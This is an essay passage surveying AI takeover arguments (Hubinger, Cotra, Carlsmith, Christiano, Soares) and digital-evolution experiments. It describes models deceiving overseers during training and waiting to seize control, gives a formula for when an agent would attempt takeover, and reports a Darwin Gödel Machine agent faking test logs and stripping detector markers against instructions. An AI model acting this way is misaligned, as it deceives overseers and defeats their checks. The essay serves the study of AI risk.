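In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered what happens if gradient descent produces a program that itself searches, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that scores best on some internal standard. They called such a program a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Developers choose the loss but not the internal standard, which training affects only through the system's behaviour.

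Suppose a developer trains a system to leave mazes, and every exit in training happens to be green. A system that looks for exits and a system that looks for green things will earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with a blue exit and a green wall, the first system will leave, while the second will go just as skilfully to the wall. An incompetent system would wander, which in most settings does less harm than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

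It is uncertain whether present systems work like this. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) distinguishes systems that follow heuristics, going straight from a situation to an action, from systems that represent possible outcomes and choose actions by how much they value those outcomes. He thought most systems at the time followed heuristics. He expected goals to matter more as developers trained systems to act coherently over longer periods, because it is hard to carry out a complicated strategy without in some sense representing its purpose.

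Ngo expects the goals that carry over to new situations to be the ones that earned reward across many tasks. He thinks these include obedience, making money (because it helps with many other goals), and producing answers that merely sound plausible to the people who rate them. He describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to those people.

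Some writers try to reach the same conclusion more quickly by counting. Many possible goals would produce good behaviour in training, but only a few are intended, so training will probably arrive at one of the others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that it would also imply that neural networks fail on all new data. Ten unseen yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, only one of which is entirely correct, yet trained networks often do well on such questions. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions gives little indication of which one it will find.

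Defenders of counting can reply that we should weight each goal by how readily training finds it. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing what training favours, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is less damaging to Ngo's argument, which gives a reason to expect training to favour particular unintended goals, namely those that earn reward when people judge badly.

### Behaving well until it stops paying

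Hubinger and colleagues also described a learned optimiser that understands it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its goals. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), builds a detailed scenario around a similar possibility. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using reinforcement learning from human feedback and other scores. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She explores what would happen under these assumptions so that others can work out which precautions are necessary, and she doesn't claim that companies will be so reckless.

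To do well on its tasks, Alex learns to plan creatively and to understand how people train and judge it. Because its judges make systematic mistakes, training rewards Alex for honesty where they can check and for skilful deception where they cannot. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The harm is limited while Alex stays in the laboratory. Later, Magma sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and they change the world faster than people can follow. At that point, taking control from people replaces pleasing them as the best way to achieve most goals.

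A simple inequality, which is not Cotra's, shows how this could happen without any change in the agent's goals. Say that the agent values continued cooperation at c, a successful takeover at t and a failed attempt at f, and that an attempt would succeed with probability p. It will make the attempt when:

p × t + (1 − p) × f > c, or equivalently p > (c − f)/(t − f)

If c is 60, t is 100 and f is 0, the agent cooperates until its chance of success passes 60 per cent. Suppose each new version raises that chance by ten points, starting at 10 per cent. People would see six well-behaved versions and then an attempt by the seventh, so the change in behaviour would be sudden even though ability had grown gradually.

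The formula also helps show what might happen after people catch an attempt in time. Cotra expects Magma to respond with a large negative reward, and fears that this would teach Alex to be more patient. In the formula, punishment lowers f. If f falls from 0 to −100, the threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent, so the next attempt comes later and is more likely to succeed. But training might also change what the agent values. If it came to value cooperation more than takeover, c would exceed t and no chance of success would be high enough. A patient agent would look much like a loyal one until the patient agent had a good opportunity to take over.

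Cotra's scenario does not depend on Alex wanting reward for its own sake. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, warns against assuming that trained systems want whatever rewards them. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he points out that he does not want to take cocaine, although it would be rewarding. Cotra allows for this by arguing that control would serve other motives just as well. But control would be of little use to an agent that simply wanted to be honest and do as people asked, so she also needs the claim that training like Magma's is unlikely to produce such an agent.

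She also concedes that her scenario is much simpler than what she expects. She thinks it more likely that progress will be slower, that different models will specialise, and that companies will continuously train models on their experience of real work. She thinks most of the argument would still apply in that world. However, deploying a series of earlier models would give people more chances to catch a model misbehaving.

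### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion, that make plans using models of the world, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. Multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold by 2070:

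| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final product if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that will not seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
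| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent, and would add a point or two for cases that do not quite fit the premises. The last column shows where disagreement matters most. Someone who is certain that safe systems are much harder to build gets 12.8 per cent, while someone who gives that premise a probability of 10 per cent gets 1.3 per cent. Being certain of the final premise hardly changes the result. Modest changes also add up when they go in the same direction. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 per cent.

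In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate had varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

A known weakness of such arguments is that dividing a claim into more premises tends to make it look less likely, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain and find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six. His other doubts suggest that the risk is lower. Specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with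 were already worried about it.

The damage premise and the one after it depend on whether people notice trouble in time. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure does a trillion dollars of damage. This is one of his reasons for leaving a 35 per cent chance that no failure will do that much. Others doubt that the warnings would come or be informative.

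### Whether trouble would show itself by degrees

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why he expects change to be continuous. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy and military power, so people would meet the most dangerous systems in a world that slightly less dangerous ones had already changed.

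As a test of this view, Christiano predicts in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that world output will double within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent recently, so even the slow outcome would be very fast by historical standards. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

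Christiano says the dispute is about what happens before superintelligence arrives, and that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more and sooner. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of the opposite view, called this framing disingenuous. Economic growth may also be the wrong thing to watch, since people could lose control of AI before its effects appear in output figures. Continuous change can still be too fast to manage. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. In Tom Davidson's model, which it discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

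Christiano does not think that gradual change makes people safe either. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes systems that seek influence and behave well while doing so helps them gain it, until some shock makes many of them fail together. He expects smaller failures first, but warns that if people are good at fixing these, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act.

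In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, predicts a "sharp left turn", when some system's abilities start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. It might master physics, biotechnology and psychology without specific training in them, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects the training that made the system safe to fail at the same time. He pictures a company whose models let operators remove them from games and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then a model's abilities suddenly increase, it reasons that shutdown would interfere with its aims, and it loses its trained willingness to accept shutdown.

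His explanation is that a system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones that people prefer. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to spread their genes, and gave them a liking for food and sex because these served that end. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception.

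Soares acknowledges that good behaviour by present models does not count against this account, since he expects them to behave well before the turn, and that sceptics may therefore stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing systems pass certain levels of ability with no such turn, though he cannot say exactly which levels.

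The takeover formula may partly explain why the two sides picture the danger so differently. Copies of one model have the same threshold, so they would all stop cooperating at about the same point. If many different agents had thresholds spread evenly between 20 and 100 per cent, an eighth of them would attempt a takeover by the time the chance of success reached 30 per cent, and seven in ten of those attempts would fail. People would then see the failures that Christiano expects, well before a successful takeover became likely. How much warning people get may depend on how varied the deployed systems are and how well they judge their own chances, as well as on how smoothly their abilities grow.

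### What human evolution can teach about training

Pope, Belrose's co-author, had earlier argued against the evolutionary example in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which traces the human leap to a peculiarity of biology. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Culture let humans pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through evolution alone.

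AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps inside a slow outer search and then deleting the results. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable gain to make by ending such waste. On goals, he similarly argues that the behaviour of modern people is poor evidence about how a trained model will act in an unfamiliar situation, because modern people learned from scratch in their own environment instead of being trained in an ancient one and then moved.

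He still considers rapid progress possible, through AI that improves AI research or AI that gathers its own training data. He expects these routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and to allow experiments in advance. He also lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no pair of them to conflict disastrously. But the advances are mostly ways of training models more efficiently, while Soares worries about a model that works out new options for itself.

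Pope also says that people should not cite evolution at all when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism behind a past case seldom applies exactly to a new one. The objection is fair, because even though Pope's explanation makes the human leap poor evidence that AI will leap at the same speed, the leap still shows what can happen when a learner finds a way to keep and build on what it learns.

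Byrnes gives that possibility more weight than Pope does. He agrees that evolution is a bad model of AI training, but argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, and that Pope concentrates on how learners transmit ideas. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data. In Byrnes's view, the publicly available models of early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out during use did not change their weights and lasted only as long as the text they were working on. In this respect, the models were more like Pope's animals, whose learning dies with them, than Pope's argument implies. Agents can already partly overcome this limit by saving notes for later copies.

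Byrnes imagines that a designer called Ev, rather than evolution, planned the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to spread their genes, so she gives them a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, tests the design in Africa, finds that it works and goes away. When she returns, people are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. Ev chose all their innate drives, but their behaviour still surprises her because they used their intelligence to create options that did not exist when she tested the design. Developers of an AI that could invent its own options would be in a similar position.

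Unlike Ev, who left, developers can stay and supervise. Byrnes accepts that this matters a great deal, and it leads him to the best argument for optimism, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. Knowing what we want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Most people have no idea how to make a devastating plague but firmly oppose making one, so a system that learned their preferences would have guidance well beyond its own abilities. Alignment would then generalise further than ability, the reverse of what Soares predicts.

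Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different kind of system. If people take part in every stage of the work, they can give their opinion on each new option as it appears. If the AI develops new ideas alone for long periods, its obedience has to survive changes in how it understands the world, and nobody has tested that. He is mostly pessimistic. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time. On this view, autonomy could increase by small steps, as companies let agents work a little longer between checks, and the surprises could come late.

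### Losing control without a hostile machine

All these writers worry about machines that work against people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path that does not require this. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI gradually fills more of these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

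Competition drives each step. A firm that keeps its staff when rivals automate loses business to them. A state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies can listen more to those companies and less to its citizens. The changes also reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence, which shapes the rules for accumulating wealth. Every AI system may still be doing exactly what its owner asked. The danger here comes from institutions no longer depending on people, unlike the dependence on machines feared in the *Erewhon* treatise.

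One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could ask obedient AI systems to warn them and protect their interests. That would help anyone who noticed the problem early. But a company that told its systems to protect human influence at the expense of profit would be at a disadvantage, and votes and property have value only while institutions respect them. States that live on oil revenue are a partial and mixed precedent. Many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The strength of institutions before AI takes over much of the work may therefore matter as much as the speed of automation.

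Tests for misaligned goals would not detect this process, because the machines involved need not have misaligned goals. Carlsmith's estimate also excludes it, since he counts only catastrophes that centre on machines seeking power in ways nobody intended. Any chance of losing control through obedient machines would be additional to his figure.

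## Experiments in which programs evolve

A programmer can let a small program copy itself millions of times with occasional errors and record which versions multiply. Such experiments, which researchers have run since 1953, provide the most direct evidence on whether complicated behaviour can develop from simple code in small steps. Some also show what happens when an experimenter tries to restrain selection.

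### Parasites in the first digital worlds

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the earliest known computer experiments of this kind at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his rules and repeats some of his work. Barricelli placed numbers in a row of 512 cells. At each step a number moves by its own value, so a 5 moves five cells to the right and a −3 moves three to the left. If it lands where another number had just been, it also leaves an extra copy of itself, at a distance set by that other number. A number therefore cannot multiply alone. When two numbers collide, a further rule either destroys both or replaces them with a new number, such as their sum, which serves as a mutation.

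Barricelli obtained groups of numbers that spread as a unit and repaired themselves after damage. Some groups were parasites that could multiply only next to a host. In a later experiment, groups competing for the same place played a simple board game, and each group's numbers determined its moves. The winner reproduced, and the groups played better over the generations.

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a richer world called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presents it as an attempt to create life in a computer. Ray wrote the first organism by hand, using 80 machine instructions that did nothing except copy themselves. Its descendants competed for processor time and for space in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that Tierra introduced occasional copying errors and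 removed the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Ray had expected to tinker for years, but a complex ecology developed the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

A shorter program takes less time to copy, so selection favoured short ones. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Some programs became short by losing their copying routine. They could still reproduce because a jump instruction in Tierra specifies a pattern instead of an address, and the processor goes to the nearest matching pattern, which may lie inside a neighbouring program. A program could not write in a neighbour's memory, but it could run the neighbour's code, and these parasites used their hosts' routines to copy themselves. Hosts then evolved whose patterns no longer matched the parasites', followed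 by hyper-parasites, which captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Ray did not write any parasites into Tierra, and the first step towards one was only a loss of code. Exploitation can therefore begin with a small change wherever programs share machinery for copying. But Ray's addressing scheme had made the sharing possible, and the victims were other programs, not people. As a precaution to protect people, he had designed Tierra's organisms to run only on a virtual computer, simulated inside the real one. He feared that programs evolving in real machine code might become worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He also thought this danger might not arise, because the machine languages of real computers are "brittle" and almost any random change to a program breaks it.

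### Stepping stones in Avida

Tierra inspired the physicist Christoph Adami, who wanted a system for controlled experiments like Richard Lenski's on bacteria. In the 2003 article *Digital Evolution*, he called Tierra "a proof of concept". His students' early versions of his own system, Avida, had bugs that sent evolution in odd directions overnight. Once it worked, Avida let researchers repeat evolution many times under identical conditions, change a single condition, and keep a complete family tree of the programs.

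*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used the Avida software to test Darwin's explanation of complicated organs, which is that they develop through simpler stages that were themselves useful. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Each new copy took over its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and the previous occupant died. Copying a program of this length introduced 0.225 mutations on average.

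A program could speed itself up by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Avida has only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. The hardest of the nine functions on offer, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the inputs agree. It takes at least five NAND operations. Here is one way to do it, with A = 1100 and B = 1010 standing in for the longer strings:

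| Step | Operation | Output | Name of the function | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| 2 | A NAND step 1 | 1011 | OR_N | 4 |
| 3 | B NAND step 1 | 1101 | OR_N again | no further reward |
| 4 | step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| 5 | step 4 NAND step 4 | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

A program that gets only as far as step 1, 2 or 4 has already earned something if it outputs the result. Lenski and his co-workers ran three versions of the experiment to find out how much these partial rewards matter:

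| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows about four times in a billion. The populations without partial rewards failed even though they tried more different programs, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million where every function earned a reward. They tried more because they had smaller genomes and shorter generations. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without partial rewards nothing preserved the pieces from which a program could build EQU.

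This is the strongest evidence that intermediate steps matter, because the populations in the first and last rows differed only in which functions Avida rewarded. Fossils cannot provide such a comparison. No particular step was essential, though, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two functions went unrewarded. The difference between 46 and 34 per cent is small enough that it might be due to chance.

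In a population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 made the program fitter, 48 made no difference to its fitness and 18 made it less fit. Two of the harmful mutations cut fitness by more than half. One of these left the program unable to perform NAND, and only two individuals ever had the resulting genome. The next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for EQU.

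The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, but 35 of the program's 60 instructions were each essential to the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also contributed to simpler functions. The design had changed in small steps, but the ability to perform EQU appeared all at once, so testing only for EQU would have shown no progress during the first 110 steps.

The researchers rewarded functions that lead towards EQU, which some readers might consider unfair. Lenski's team replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards. Their reply is convincing as biology, but it limits what the experiment implies about hostile machines. Selection will build a complicated harmful ability only if enough of its parts are rewarded in their own right. For an AI agent that copies itself to another computer, many of the parts probably are, since renting a server, moving files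 and fixing a failed installation are ordinary paid work. Hidden selfishness is a harder case, because somebody would have to show that being slightly deceptive is already rewarded. If AI training resembled Avida in the respect shown in the middle row, withholding rewards for one or two worrying skills might do little to keep a system from reaching the ability they lead to.

### Self-copiers from random bytes

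Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that copied itself. The main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, ten are instructions in a modified version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions, and most of the rest do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code.

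The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end and runs the result until it finishes or reaches a limit of 8,192 steps. Program and data share one string, so the code can overwrite itself and the other program. The computer then cuts the string in half, returns both halves to the pool and repeats the process with other pairs. A round of these pairings is called an epoch.

The researchers set no target and didn't score the strings. But if a string happens to contain a loop that copies it over whatever string comes next, its descendants soon fill the pool. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole pool, because copies compress much better than random bytes.

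With a small background rate of mutation, self-copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one handwritten self-copier, it or its descendants took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. Without a planted self-copier, only three of 1,000 runs ended in a takeover that early, so self-copiers were seldom present from the start. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and they happened in about half the runs of one version that had neither mutation nor new randomness in the pairings. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

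Self-copying programs also appeared in experiments with the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. The first ones used the processor's stack, a region of memory for temporary storage, and formed groups of coexisting variants. Programs that copied whole blocks of memory with a single instruction usually replaced them later. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no self-copier appeared even after billions of executions, although handwritten ones spread readily.

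In July 2026 two of the original researchers and three colleagues published a more deflationary account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a paper named after the modified language, used a new test that recognises a single self-copier before it spreads. The test runs a program against random partners through several generations of copying, and checks whether most of its bytes survive in place. They could now compare the original system with simply generating random strings and testing each one:

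| Method | Programs tested for each self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with bytes in the proportions that the rewriting system produces | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful byte value in the instruction group | 94,000 |

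Completely random strings did worse than the rewriting system, but random strings with a suitable mixture of bytes did much better. Generating a new string every time changes more than that system does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried a rate closer to the system's, altering between one byte in 200 and one in 50 per round. At those rates the best mixture still needed only 0.5 to 1.9 million programs to find a self-copier, while changes drawn evenly from all byte values needed 200 to 950 million. The successful mixtures depended on people knowing which bytes are instructions. Even so, the results remove the reason for thinking that interaction between programs is unusually good at discovering self-copying. Interaction mainly helps a self-copier spread once it exists.

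Random search probably works because some self-copying programs are very short. Knierim and her co-workers mention one of only four bytes. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, sequences of four bytes, and a given one can start at 61 places in a 64-byte string, so by rough arithmetic it should turn up in about one random string in 70 million. The measured rate of one in 29 million is of the same order, as one would expect if a few different short sequences work. The shortest self-copier that the 2024 team wrote for any version of SUBLEQ is 25 bytes long, and there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of that length. Many of them might work, but probably not enough for random search to be likely to find one.

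Besides length, the system itself can be an obstacle to self-copying. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that a system can be able to carry out every possible computation and still not support self-copying machines, though von Neumann's design might suggest otherwise. Their example contains any number of small computers that move along a tape and mark the cells they visit. A computer halts when it meets another or enters a cell that another has marked. Each can compute whatever any computer can, but none can pass on the information that a copy would need.

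So self-copying can begin without anyone intending it, in a language where a very short piece of code is enough. This helps explain the first step of the path, but it has little bearing on AI agents. Moving a large model to another machine takes far more than four bytes of instructions, and an agent that managed it would have gained the ability through training.

### Solutions that nobody asked for

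Engineers also use genetic algorithms to solve practical problems, and the results often amount to reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such cases and other surprises from more than 50 researchers.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, selecting them for speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because a fall from a height is fast. Researchers testing GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scored one program on whether its output was in the right order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, which left the scoring function with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that variant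 and all its rivals.

These programs were far too simple to understand that they were cheating. Random changes are more likely to produce a program that returns an empty list than one that sorts correctly, and both received the same score. The collection cannot show how often this happens, because its editors asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90, though they say a gap between the intended and the actual target is probably the most common surprise in the field.

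The case most relevant to human control comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop a population from reproducing any faster so that he could study another effect by itself. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Rates stayed level for a while, as he expected, but then began to rise.

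Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs but reproduce quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but reproduction rates still rose gradually. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. A mutant that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking harmless in its only test. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking reproduction along whole family lines and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

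Each organism in this experiment ran a fixed program, without knowing that it was in a test or planning to deceive anyone. Ofria's control kept failing because the make-up of the population shifted each time he changed the test, much as it did in the earlier worked example with the inconspicuous copies. The result partly answers Boudry and Friederich, who doubted that concealment could build up under a breeder's supervision. But Avida strongly rewarded fast reproduction, which was what Ofria was trying to suppress. A developer who rewards honest work and also screens for dishonesty would create less pressure towards concealment, though some would remain if dishonest work sometimes scored higher. Ofria also eventually succeeded, by monitoring behaviour over time instead of relying on a single examination.

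### Evolution that writes useful code

In 2020, Google researchers tested whether evolution could produce machine learning algorithms. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started with empty programs and mutated them by adding, removing and altering basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from its errors. The system scored the programs on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population and removed the oldest program.

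Over time AutoML-Zero produced simple linear models, then small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, and then refinements that human researchers had also invented. The best evolved program classified about 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, against 82 per cent for a small hand-designed network. The benchmark was modest, and far larger systems had already done much better on full-sized tasks. AutoML-Zero is relevant here because evolution from an empty program rediscovered gradient descent, the method used to train present language models, although people had chosen the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks.

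Later systems use language models to vary programs. Random mutation breaks most programs, the brittleness Ray noticed in real machine code, whereas a language model can propose changes that run and may improve the program. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models rewrite parts of a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better ones are rewritten again. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the standard approach based on Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve's scheduling improvements had recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that the system had cut the training time of Gemini, on which it runs, by 1 per cent, though people chose every problem and every test.

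The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies this method to the coding agent itself. Researchers from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia began with one simple agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round, the program picks agents from the archive, has them modify their own code, tests the results on programming problems and stores those that still work. It keeps even mediocre agents because they may lead to better ones, as backward steps did in Avida. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The changes to the code were practical, such as adding better tools for editing files, or generating several solutions and choosing among them. Newer models have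 long since overtaken those scores.

Some agents also gamed their evaluation. In some cases an agent falsely reported that it had tested its code, and the underlying model had written a fake log showing that the tests had passed. The researchers then tried to breed out such invented results, using a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's records. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, while still inventing results. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every modification. This resembles GenProg's deletion of the answer files, except that the change came from a model that could read the code it was altering. The experiment ran in an isolated environment and, as Boudry argued, was still a breeder scenario.

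Digital Red Queen (2026), a paper from Sakana AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evolved programs against changing opponents instead of a fixed target. The programs competed in Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs share the memory of a virtual computer and try to crash each other. In every round, a language model wrote and revised a new program to beat the winners of all earlier rounds, so the opposition kept getting stronger. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had not been evolved against. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different.

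That convergence is some evidence that competition pushes unrelated systems towards the same behaviour. But Core War allows only one way to win, so good players were likely to resemble one another anyway. The virtual computer kept the fighting away from real machines, as Ray's had done 35 years earlier. Aggression was the object of the game, so the experiment cannot show that aggression would arise among programs that people reward for something else.

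### Where novelty runs out

Simple code has evolved into parasites and logic circuits, but so far it has not gone on to evolve anything like intelligence. Barricelli found that worlds with the same rule everywhere produced self-copying groups but not open-ended evolution, meaning a continuing supply of new kinds of organism. Worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer. Ray wanted Tierra to repeat the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and wrote that his first results fell far short of it. The most complex ability to evolve in the 2003 Avida study was comparing two numbers, one of the tasks the researchers had chosen to reward.

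Selection itself is one cause of the plateau. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage that mutates less has fitter offspring in the short run. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which organisms could evolve their own mutation rates. Researchers had expected this to improve the results, but the rates fell to zero and adaptation stopped. Evolving programs have also filled up with useless code, which protects them by making a random change less likely to hit anything important. The useless code also makes helpful changes rarer, and eventually the programs become so large that testing them takes too long. In *Computational Life*, the very short self-copiers that sometimes appeared in one environment were also very stable and hardly changed afterwards.

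These failures might only reflect small worlds and short runs. An Avida population of 3,600 over about 16,000 generations is tiny by biological standards, and the Z80 experiments did produce several waves of better self-copiers. A larger world with more varied problems might go further, as Barricelli's patchwork did. But researchers have been trying to build one for decades, while computers have become enormously more powerful, and nobody has yet evolved anything close to general intelligence from simple self-copying code. More computing power does not seem to be enough without an environment where programs keep meeting new problems that they can partly solve with the abilities they already have.

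The language-model systems get past some of these limits, but they do not start from simple code. The models behind AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Digital Red Queen had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including programs, before evolution began. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolution changed the tools and instructions around the model but not its weights, and much of the improvement came from making better use of the model's existing abilities. Its false test logs also came from this earlier training, because the model had learned what a successful test log looks like before the first round, whereas Avida organisms needed many generations of selection to behave differently in a test.

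## Experiments on whether small faults in training grow into larger ones

Ordinary training changes a model's weights, unlike the evolution in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It can also reward small faults that developers overlook, such as flattering answers or code that passes its tests without doing the task. If learning one of these faults makes a model more likely to commit worse ones, its behavior could worsen step by step, even without selection among many models. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by rewarding or demonstrating a minor fault and then measuring what else changes.

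### From flattery to tampering

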